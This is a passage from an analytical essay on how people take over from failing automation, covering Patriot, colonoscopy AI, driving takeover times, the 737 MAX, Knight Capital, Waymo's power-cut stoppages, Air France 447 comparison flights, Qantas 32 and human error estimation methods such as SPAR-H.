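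The Army relied on the crews to catch such mistakes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its development, studied the shootdowns and blamed two decisions made long before them. Designers had automated one function after another without working out what job this left for the crew, and the Army had trained crews mainly through drills of set sequences, performed quickly and correctly against standard attacks. The drills prepared crews to operate the console, but in Iraq they also had to judge whether the computer's classification made sense, which Hawley thought took far more experience than they had. Bainbridge had described the same mismatch twenty years earlier, when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

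An experienced crew would have had good reason to doubt a missile alert. The US and its allies flew about 41,000 sorties during the invasion, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If a system recognised every real missile and misclassified one sortie in a thousand as a missile (an invented rate), it would report 41 false missiles and nine real ones. A drill in which every missile on the screen is real gives crews no practice in judging whether an alert is false.

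It is less certain that better training would have saved the Tornado. The crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide. They received no identification signal from the aircraft, probably because its transponder had failed, and their own communications equipment had not arrived. A British board of inquiry found the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile too broad. The board also criticised the training, which had covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms. The drills had a purpose too, since a crew that deliberates over a real ballistic missile may be too late to intercept it. Hawley's explanation is plausible, but he reached it after the event, and nobody has compared crews with different training in the same situation.

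### Skill loss with AI tools

The most direct evidence of skill loss with an AI tool comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025). They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

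The fall is probably too large to be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Its cause is much less clear, because the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Gan and Gan point out that changes in effort or in the mix of patients could also have lowered the rate.

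After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Most randomised trials have found that such tools raise detection, so something besides unaided skill may have changed. Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become used to the computer pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully might improve as soon as someone points this out, whereas one who has lost the skill needs retraining. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations at intervals, with and without a reminder to search carefully.

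A 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied how people learn a skill rather than how they lose one. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the experiment covered only a single session. It bears most directly on Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never done the job by hand.

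It is also unclear how far the older research applies to generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026) notes that these systems can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and specify it all at once, on almost any subject. It argues that researchers established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators doing narrow tasks. The tasks were narrow, but most of the operators in the meta-analysis were students who had practised briefly, so they may be closer in training to ordinary users of generative AI than to nuclear crews.

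An organisation may also let skills fade even if no one is careless. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both an automated checker and people to catch errors, and must decide how much practice to pay for. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors human skill prevents while the checker works, so the less practice is worth paying for. In their illustration, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker stops paying for routine practice, and catches 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the incentive to cut practice would exist in any organisation where a better machine makes human skill less useful day to day.

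People can partly make up for lost skill by being quicker to suspect an error. In the same illustration, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 per cent raises detection from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no improvement in skill. Retraining takes longer to help. Suppose that people lose 10 per cent of their skill each month and that new training takes four months to have an effect. To keep their skill at or above a required level of 1 until then, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, because their skill will shrink three times before the training takes effect.

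## How much time a takeover needs

A takeover fails when it takes longer than its time budget, which is the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the last moment when anyone can prevent harm. A waterworks operator who hears the alarm, stays calm, suspects the sensor and remembers how to stop the pump will still send out bad water if all of this takes fifty minutes and the time budget is shorter.

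It can be hard to tell when the time budget starts and ends. The waterworks operator has 40 minutes counting from the alarm, or 100 counting from when the pump's rate began to rise. The second figure is too high because the rise was so easy to miss. The operator can also delay the end by closing the outlet, which leaves more time to find the fault.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose that operators at some plant complete a certain takeover in a median time of 60 seconds and have 180 seconds to do it. Times like these usually have a long tail to the right, because nobody can be much more than 60 seconds faster than the median, but a few people will be several minutes slower. A common way to describe them is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8 (an invented figure, like the others here), about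 two thirds of takeovers last between 27 and 134 seconds. The mean is

60 × e^(0.8²/2) ≈ 83 seconds

which is less than half the time available. The share of takeovers that come too late is

P(T > 180) = 1 − Φ(ln(180/60) / 0.8) = 1 − Φ(1.37) ≈ 8.5 per cent

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. So about one takeover in twelve fails, although the average one ends with more than a minute and a half to spare.

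To cut failures to 1 per cent with the same operators, the designers would have to allow about 386 seconds. They could also change the operators' times. Reducing the median to 40 seconds would leave 3 per cent of takeovers late, whereas keeping the median at 60 seconds and halving the log standard deviation would leave only 0.3 per cent late. In this example, it is better to find out why some takeovers take five minutes than to make the typical one faster.

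The time available also varies. If it is also lognormal, with a median of 180 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5, and is independent of the time needed, the failure rate rises to about 12 per cent. In real emergencies, operators probably tend to have less time when they need more, because a severe fault can set off more alarms and leave less time to deal with them. Methods for estimating how often operators fail therefore treat available time as a major factor.

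### Takeover times in driving

Researchers have measured takeover times most often in partly automated cars. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies supplied 520 average times, one for each group and set of conditions, with a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a one-minute countdown.

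That standard deviation describes differences between experimental conditions, so it can't show how much individual drivers differ. The difference between means and medians gives a rough idea of that. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. In a lognormal distribution, that ratio corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.48, so drivers' times are less skewed than those at the invented plant. If all drivers followed one such distribution with a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 1.4 per cent of them would take more than 7 seconds to make their first move. This rough calculation leaves out the drivers who did worst, because participants sometimes failed to respond at all and the reported averages don't include them.

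To find out what lengthens takeovers, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment, which removes many other differences between studies.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic on the road* | +0.49 |
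| Doing a visual task with the hands free | +0.29 |
| Receiving a request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone* | −1.41 |

*Five or fewer studies.

The overall mean includes many times from people who had recently practised taking over, because each participant went through more than one condition in 92 of the 129 studies. A driver who has to take over for the first time in months will probably be slower than that mean. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where drivers have less reason to hurry.

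Drivers have taken over faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But the drivers in company data like these are usually trained test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast someone reading a book would respond.

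A newer meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving* by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, covers 51 studies and gives its results as percentages. Alerting the driver shortened takeovers by 64.7 per cent, and a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, shortened them by 14.8 per cent. Each extra lane lengthened them by 14.2 per cent and each extra second of time budget by 1.8 per cent. Sekadakis's *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving* contains the underlying equation, which gives the same effects in seconds, such as 4.1 for an alert and 0.9 for a lane. Dividing the seconds by the percentages gives about 6.3 seconds in almost every case, so the percentages seem to be shares of a reference time of that length, which is more than twice Zhang's average.

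In both meta-analyses, drivers took longer to take over when they had more time available, but the results for urgency conflict. In Zhang's statistical model, a typical takeover lasts 2.15 seconds in a highly urgent situation and 3.43 seconds in one of low urgency, whereas Sekadakis and Yannis found that urgent requests lengthened takeovers by 36.7 per cent. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues defined urgency largely by the time budget, while Sekadakis's equation includes the budget separately, so its urgency effect may reflect whatever else made those situations difficult. Traffic lengthened takeovers in Zhang's analysis but shortened them in the newer one. Zhang's result comes partly from comparisons within experiments, so it is less likely to reflect other differences between studies, but those comparisons were few.

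### Touching the controls and regaining control

Measured takeover times are short partly because of when researchers stop timing. Liang and colleagues distinguish two common definitions. Some studies stop timing when the driver's hands are back on the wheel or the driver has pressed a button to resume driving. Others stop at the first deliberate input, usually defined as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10 per cent of the way. The time to get hands on the wheel varies little between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex, so it is a poor measure of how long a driver needs to understand what is happening.

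Drivers make their first deliberate input well before the car is stable again. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off, whether or not they could predict when it would. That is more than ten times the average in the meta-analysis, though a driver may not need all of that time to avoid a crash, because a car can be reasonably safe before its steering is perfectly steady.

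A fast first response can also be a bad one. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and a moderate increase in crashes. Haste may cause some of this, but dangerous situations also demand fast responses and would produce more crashes even if haste did no harm. In a simulator experiment, Sekadakis compared an ordinary display with one that combined sights, sounds and vibration. With the richer display, drivers noticed the request sooner and had fewer close encounters with other vehicles, but they took longer over the takeover, so judging the displays by takeover time alone would have favored the worse one.

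### How long should the budget be?

Studies of distracted drivers most commonly give them 7 seconds to take over. At 120 km/h, a car covers 233 metres in that time, so its sensors must detect the problem from at least that far away. Giving drivers more time requires longer-range sensors, a lower speed, or a warning from other vehicles or a map.

Liang and colleagues propose a budget made up of two parts:

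time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete a manoeuvre after the first input. Across ten experiments that led to a recommended budget, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the remaining buffer averaged 6 seconds. Liang and colleagues infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. This is weak evidence, because eight of the ten recommended budgets were at least as long as the longest one tested in that experiment. If an experiment tests budgets of 5 and 7 seconds and drivers do better with 7, they may still need longer.

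Very long time budgets can also cause problems, because drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may treat it as a false alarm. One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable, but older drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues argue that the car should use cameras, sensors on the controls and traffic information to predict how long its particular driver will need, and make its request early enough. This is a sensible aim when the car can detect the problem in advance. In a sudden failure, the time available depends on the fault, and the car may have only 5 seconds even if it correctly predicts that the driver needs 12.

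### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft designers also have to assume how quickly pilots will respond to a failure. Boeing made such an assumption for MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which it added to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by adjusting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that sets the balance between nose-up and nose-down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. The pilot could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, it started again five seconds later.

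The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the risk that MCAS would act when it should not. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, oppose it with the ordinary controls and take "immediate action" to remove the extra force on the control column. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which includes cutting off the stabiliser's electric motor with two switches. Boeing therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how much protection against the failure the design must have.

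Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but it did not simulate the faulty angle-of-attack sensor behind the movement. That fault would also have produced a stall warning and disagreements between the two pilots' instruments. Without these, the pilots in the simulator had only one problem to recognise, and its signs were clear.

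On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his instruments showed lower speeds and heights than the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered the movement, but MCAS started again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but not fully at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

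Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the right. This crew knew about the cut-off switches, discussed them and apparently used them after the second MCAS movement. But the stabiliser was still set too far nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser, which suggests that the crew had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

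A single assumed reaction time would not describe either the Lion Air or the Ethiopian Airlines failure well. The Lion Air pilots reacted quickly enough to counter MCAS more than 20 times, but they never finished diagnosing the problem, and each new stabiliser movement took up attention they needed for that. They had learned to recognise a runaway stabiliser that moves continuously, while this one moved in bursts and stopped whenever they opposed it. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches but did not restore the aircraft's balance.

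A different crew had survived the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same faulty readings and warnings. After several MCAS movements, the captain used the switches to cut off the stabiliser motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then flew to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but on all three the pilots responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

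The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require manufacturers to consider all the alerts a failure can produce, and develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. It also asked for displays that show pilots which action is most urgent. The board relied on preliminary accident reports and did not analyse what the pilots did, according to an NTSB press release. Its criticism also applies to FAA guidance, which allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would act immediately.

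The NTSB's report gives no figure for "immediate". A US House committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. One slow response is weak evidence about the average pilot, but it is an important warning if a slow response can destroy the aircraft.

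### Knight Capital

Financial losses can build up even faster. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated this function. When the eighth server received the signal, it repeatedly sent orders to the exchanges without counting how many shares it had already bought or sold.

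The system turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning. Knight lost an average of roughly $10 million for each minute people spent looking for the cause.

Senior staff saw a large position growing as soon as the market opened, but the monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits it was meant to help enforce, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The position was in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where it came from. The technology team then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained the old function,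 and they began making the same error.

Removing new software that appears to cause trouble is usually sensible, which is probably why the team tried it. Their mistake resembles the waterworks operator's choice to start the spare pump. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting would have stopped the losses even if nobody understood them. But it would also have interrupted at least part of Knight's business, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and employees without instructions might reasonably hesitate to do that.

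A person could hardly have been fast enough to keep the loss small. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The final positions built up at an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the system would have passed the limit in less than a second. An automatic stop could have acted on the limit.

Knight did have an earlier chance to catch the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name as part of an error. The market opened at 9:30, so the first e-mail came 89 minutes before the missed server could do much harm. But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them, so in practice the people on duty had almost no time to respond. A simple change in who received the messages, and how, could have made them a usable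 warning.

### One operator, many machines

So far, each operator has had one system to deal with. A company that runs many similar machines can save money by having a small team respond to all of them, since most machines need no help most of the time. A common formula from robotics estimates how many machines one person can cover:

number of machines = time a machine runs alone / time a request takes + 1

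If each machine runs for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, one person can cover 21 machines. This assumes that requests come one at a time. Random requests sometimes overlap, so a company should keep people in reserve.

Suppose three people cover 60 vehicles, each of which needs help about once an hour for 30 seconds. The work takes up only a sixth of the team's time, so the team might look too large. If the requests are independent, standard queueing theory predicts that all three people will be busy for about 1.5 per cent of new requests, and that those requests will wait about 12 seconds on average.

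Now suppose that something affects every vehicle at once and all 60 send a request together. Each person has 20 requests to deal with. The last vehicles wait nine and a half minutes before anyone looks at them, and get their answer after

(60 / 3) × 30 seconds = 600 seconds

or ten minutes. If a vehicle needs its answer within a minute, the team can help six of the 60 in time. To help all of them within a minute, the company would need 30 people, ten times as many as it employs. The figure of 30 seconds is also optimistic in such an event, because each request requires the operator to understand a different street, and the operator was not watching any of them beforehand. The same sum applies to someone who has to approve the actions of many AI agents at once.

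### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Some of its cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams.

Waymo published its own account three days later. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm this choice and waits for the answer. The worker doesn't drive the car. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that the power cut caused a sudden peak in requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers, which contributed to congestion. Waymo suspended its service and had the cars pull over so it could return them to their depots.

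The account fits the queueing example well. According to Waymo, the checks had worked in smaller power cuts and dated from an early stage when it ran fewer cars. The number of requests in a city-wide failure grows with the number of cars, so a procedure that is only cautious with a small fleet can block streets once the fleet is large. But Waymo did not say how many requests there were, how many people answered them or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't calculate how far demand exceeded capacity. Waymo also had an interest in presenting the stops as an excess of caution. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage without a long wait, but not how many had to wait longer.

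Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the number of requests, which is usually cheaper than employing people for a peak that may come once a year, but it also removes some of the human checks on the cars' decisions. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the remote workers corrected the cars rather than confirming what they were about to do. Waymo's account did not include those figures.

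A stopped taxi is a milder failure than an aircraft in a dive, because its passengers can usually wait ten minutes without coming to harm. The remote worker has much less time if an ambulance is stuck behind the taxi, and may not know it is there.

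## How often operators fail and how often they recover the situation

Most of the takeovers described so far ended badly, because those are the ones investigators write reports about. The Lion Air crew who landed safely with a faulty sensor are known mainly because the next crew to fly the aircraft died when it crashed. Measuring how often operators fail requires also counting the takeovers that went well.

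### What accident files leave out

Suppose that operators at a group of plants take over 1,000 times in ten years and fail ten times. They succeed 99 per cent of the time, but the accident file contains only the ten failures. Because of this selection effect, a reader who saw only the file might think that operators hardly ever manage a takeover.

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a common claim that human failure is responsible for 50 to 90 per cent of accidents, depending on the industry, and cites a figure of 94 per cent for road crashes in the United States. These are shares of accidents, so they don't measure how often people fail. If drivers and cars both became ten times more reliable, there would be far fewer crashes, but the share due to drivers would still be 94 per cent.

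The selection effect also distorts explanations. Suppose eight of the ten crews in the file had skipped a checklist. If 80 per cent of the successful crews skipped it too, skipping it doesn't explain why these ten crews failed when others didn't. It might still have contributed to the accidents, since the checklist might have saved the crews who skipped it.

### Other flights with iced probes

The crew of Air France 447 stalled the aircraft after ice blocked its speed probes. To find successful cases, French investigators at BEA then studied thirteen other flights in which Airbus A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. Four were Air France flights, and the rest came from four other airlines. All were in cloud between 34,000 and 39,000 feet and met some turbulence. The longest continuous loss of valid speed readings was three minutes and twenty seconds.

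| What happened | Flights (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnected by itself | 13 |
| Aircraft stayed within its flight envelope | 13 |
| Crew regained the use of the autopilot | 13 |
| Crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| Crew did not identify the problem as unreliable speed readings | 4 |
| Crew showed any sign of applying the procedure for it | 0 |

BEA inferred the last row from flight data and the crews' accounts. The procedure required pilots to switch off the flight directors and automatic thrust, and to set a specific nose angle and engine power. On these flights the flight directors came back on by themselves, the engines often stayed at the power they had when the automatic thrust cut out, and nobody tried to set the required nose angle.

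Pilots gave some reasons for this in the seventeen crew reports that BEA compared, two of which came from these thirteen flights. Some said there were so many warnings that it was hard to choose a procedure. Others were certain that their speed readings were wrong, so a procedure whose title referred to doubtful readings did not seem to apply.

The crew of Flight 447 did not apply the procedure either. BEA lists this among the events that led to the accident, but it can't be what set that crew apart from the crews of the thirteen flights. The clearest difference is that the pilot of Flight 447 caused the climb with his own inputs, while the pilots on the thirteen flights generally kept the nose at its cruising angle or descended. Apart from the deliberate descents, the altitude of those thirteen aircraft varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. BEA noted nine cases of stall warnings on these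 flights and traced only one to a distinct movement of the controls.

A safe landing doesn't prove that a crew handled the problem well. On seven flights the crew re-engaged the autopilot during the event. Two of these crews took a risk, probably without knowing it, by re-engaging it when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. BEA warns that an autopilot using false speeds could move the controls in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

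One of 30 flights crashed, or about 3 per cent, counting the thirteen flights, the fifteen others with crew reports, Flight 447 and the 2003 flight on which both pilots pulled back their sticks. Even if these flights were a random sample, one crash in 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1 to 17 per cent. They aren't a random sample, because BEA could study only events it knew about and had enough information on. Crews probably had other brief losses of airspeed readings that BEA never heard about, so the true crash rate is likely to be lower than 3 per cent.

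The failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. None of the thirteen crews followed the procedure, but none crashed, so the rate was 100 per cent if failure means not following the procedure and 0 per cent if it means crashing.

### Malfunctions on normal flights

In 2013 a working group advising the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on how pilots use cockpit automation. The group used accident and incident reports, along with records made by observers who sat in cockpits during normal flights. It found that pilots frequently deal with risks before any harm occurs, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. Pilots had to manage an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of normal flights.

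Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA later used this figure to compare failures with successes. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80 per cent of the accidents, it played a part in about 310. If pilots managed a malfunction on a fifth of all flights, they did so on about 49 million flights, or some 157,000 for every accident involving human error.

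The comparison is a useful correction, but the ratio greatly overstates how often pilots prevent accidents. A malfunction can be as minor as the loss of one of several backups, and most of those 49 million flights would have landed safely even if the pilots had ignored the fault. A fair count would include only the flights that would have crashed if the pilots had not stepped in, and nobody can directly observe which flights those were.

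Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that their field has learned too much from failures and too little from successes. They say systems mostly function because people vary how they work to make up for gaps in the design. Engineers tend to treat this variation as a source of error. Hollnagel and Dekker cite a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of a new monitoring system for heart operations. The staff found its standard display unsuitable for following rapid changes in blood pressure, so they set up a different one before every operation.

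This is a good example of people rescuing a poor design, but it doesn't establish how often variation helps. The pilot of Flight 447 also departed from what other crews did, with fatal results. Hollnagel and Dekker's argument gives a strong reason to collect successful cases, but researchers must count them alongside the failures to tell whether variation does more good than harm in a particular job.

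### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard left Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the wing, causing fuel leaks and damaging hydraulic and electrical systems. According to the Australian investigation report, the crew saw 43 messages on their main warning display in the first minute. They landed back at Singapore about an hour and three-quarters after the failure, stopping with roughly 150 metres of runway left, and nobody was hurt.

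The crew had plenty of time because the autopilot stayed on, the other engines kept running and the aircraft remained controllable. They could circle near the airport while they went through the procedures for the first set of messages, which took about 50 minutes. Flight 447, by contrast, left its flight envelope in less than a minute.

There were also more pilots than usual in the cockpit, five in total, because a senior captain was assessing the captain, Richard de Crespigny, and another was supervising the assessment. De Crespigny could fly the aircraft while his first officer dealt with the messages. One of the other pilots went into the cabin to look at the wing, and others worked out whether the damaged aircraft could stop on the runway. Even with five pilots, reading and acting on the messages took most of their attention.

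De Crespigny later wrote that he could not keep track of everything that had failed, so he began to ask what still worked. The list of failures was long and kept changing, and the crew had to combine its items to work out what the aircraft could still do. A landing requires only a few things, such as enough lift, control, thrust and braking, and the crew could check each of them. The symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island follow similar reasoning. Before the approach, the crew also tested how the aircraft handled at low speed while they were high enough to recover from a problem.

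After the plane landed, fuel was leaking near hot brakes, and one engine kept running for more than two hours because the crew could not shut it down. The crew kept the passengers aboard while firefighters dealt with the leak, since an evacuation by slide would have put hundreds of people beside spilt fuel and a running engine.

This case has its own selection problem, because people remember it as an exceptional recovery. The account of the crew's reasoning comes largely from the captain, and nobody can rerun the flight with only two pilots or with a crew who kept working from the list of failures. The claim that time mattered is the easiest to accept, since neither the extra pilots nor the change of strategy would have helped much if the aircraft had been about to stall.

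### Estimating the chance of an error

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant can't wait for enough accidents to count. They estimate a human error probability, which is the chance that a person fails at a defined task in defined conditions. When there are records, it is simply

human error probability = number of failures / number of opportunities to fail

Few records exist of rare emergencies, so analysts start from a general error probability and adjust it. The best-known early method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst using THERP divides a task into small steps, looks up an error probability for each in a table, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. For a crew diagnosing a single abnormal event, the handbook gives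 a one in ten chance of failure if they have ten minutes, and one in 1,000 if they have thirty. Swain and Guttmann based many of their figures on expert judgement because data were scarce. Xiao and colleagues report that scarce data and reliance on expert judgement still limit the field.

SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is simpler. Under its 2005 manual, the analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action and multiplies it by eight factors, each equal to 1 in ordinary conditions. The table gives the values of five factors for a plant running at power. The other three cover written procedures, fitness for duty and how well the organisation manages its work.

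| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Barely adequate: 10; extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 | Just enough: 10; at least 5 times enough: 0.1; at least 50 times enough: 0.01 |
| Stress | High: 2; extreme: 5 | High: 2; extreme: 5 |
| Complexity | Moderate: 2; high: 5; obvious diagnosis: 0.1 | Moderate: 2; high: 5 |
| Training and experience | Low: 10; high: 0.5 | Low: 3; high: 0.5 |
| Interface | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50; good: 0.5 | Poor: 10; missing or misleading: 50; good: 0.5 |

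If the time is inadequate, failure is certain and the other factors don't matter.

Take the waterworks operator, and assume that SPAR-H applies outside nuclear plants. An analyst might judge that stress is high (2), the fault is moderately complex (2), the operator has little experience of such faults (10) and the interface is poor (10), with everything else ordinary. The estimate for diagnosis is then

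0.01 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 10 = 4

A probability can't be 4. When three or more factors make matters worse, SPAR-H therefore uses a corrected formula, in which F is the product of the factors:

human error probability = (base rate × F) / (base rate × (F − 1) + 1)

With F at 400, this gives 4/4.99, or about 80 per cent. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by F, instead of the probability. The base rate of 0.01 is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 400 gives 400 to 99, again about 80 per cent. The resulting probability stays below one however large F becomes.

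For the action, suppose that stress is high (×2), the operator is out of practice (×3) and everything else is ordinary. Only two factors raise the risk, so no correction applies, and the estimated probability of error is 0.001 × 2 × 3 = 0.006. SPAR-H adds the diagnosis and action estimates, which gives about 81 per cent for the whole task, nearly all of it from the diagnosis.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. If a second analyst considers the operator's experience ordinary, F falls to 40 and the estimate for diagnosis falls to 29 per cent. If that analyst also decides that forty minutes is more time than the diagnosis normally needs, F falls to 4 and the estimate to 4 per cent. The first analyst's estimate is then about twenty times the second's, although both have followed the manual.

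The threshold for the correction can also lower the estimate when conditions get worse. An operator with low experience (×10) and a poor interface (×10) has an estimated failure probability of 0.01 × 100, or 100 per cent. If the analyst adds high stress, there are three bad factors and the correction applies, so the estimate drops to 67 per cent. SPAR-H also treats the factors as independent, although a complex fault can itself cause high stress.

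### Testing the estimates at Halden

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) summarises a test of THERP, SPAR-H and other methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) against real crews at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed nuclear crews each went through four simulated emergencies without knowing beforehand what would happen. Thirteen teams of analysts used the methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at each of fifteen tasks, without seeing how the crews had done. The staff who analysed the crews' performance didn't know the predictions.

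Two of the emergencies began with a broken tube in one of the plant's steam generators, and the crew had to find out which generator was leaking and isolate it. The same fourteen crews did this task in a simple and a complex version, and all of them succeeded in the simple one. In the complex version, the steam-side radiation readings that normally help to identify the leak had failed, and because of this seven crews did not complete the task as the study required.

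The estimates varied widely between methods, even though the teams had detailed descriptions of the emergencies and strict definitions of failure. The most consequential errors in the estimates were for the hardest tasks, where some teams predicted far fewer failures than occurred. Some had left diagnosis out of the calculation, and others had correctly listed what would trouble the crews but hadn't allowed for it in their estimates. Many also ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently cautious, so the NRC warns regulators against assuming that a particular method will give a safe upper limit.

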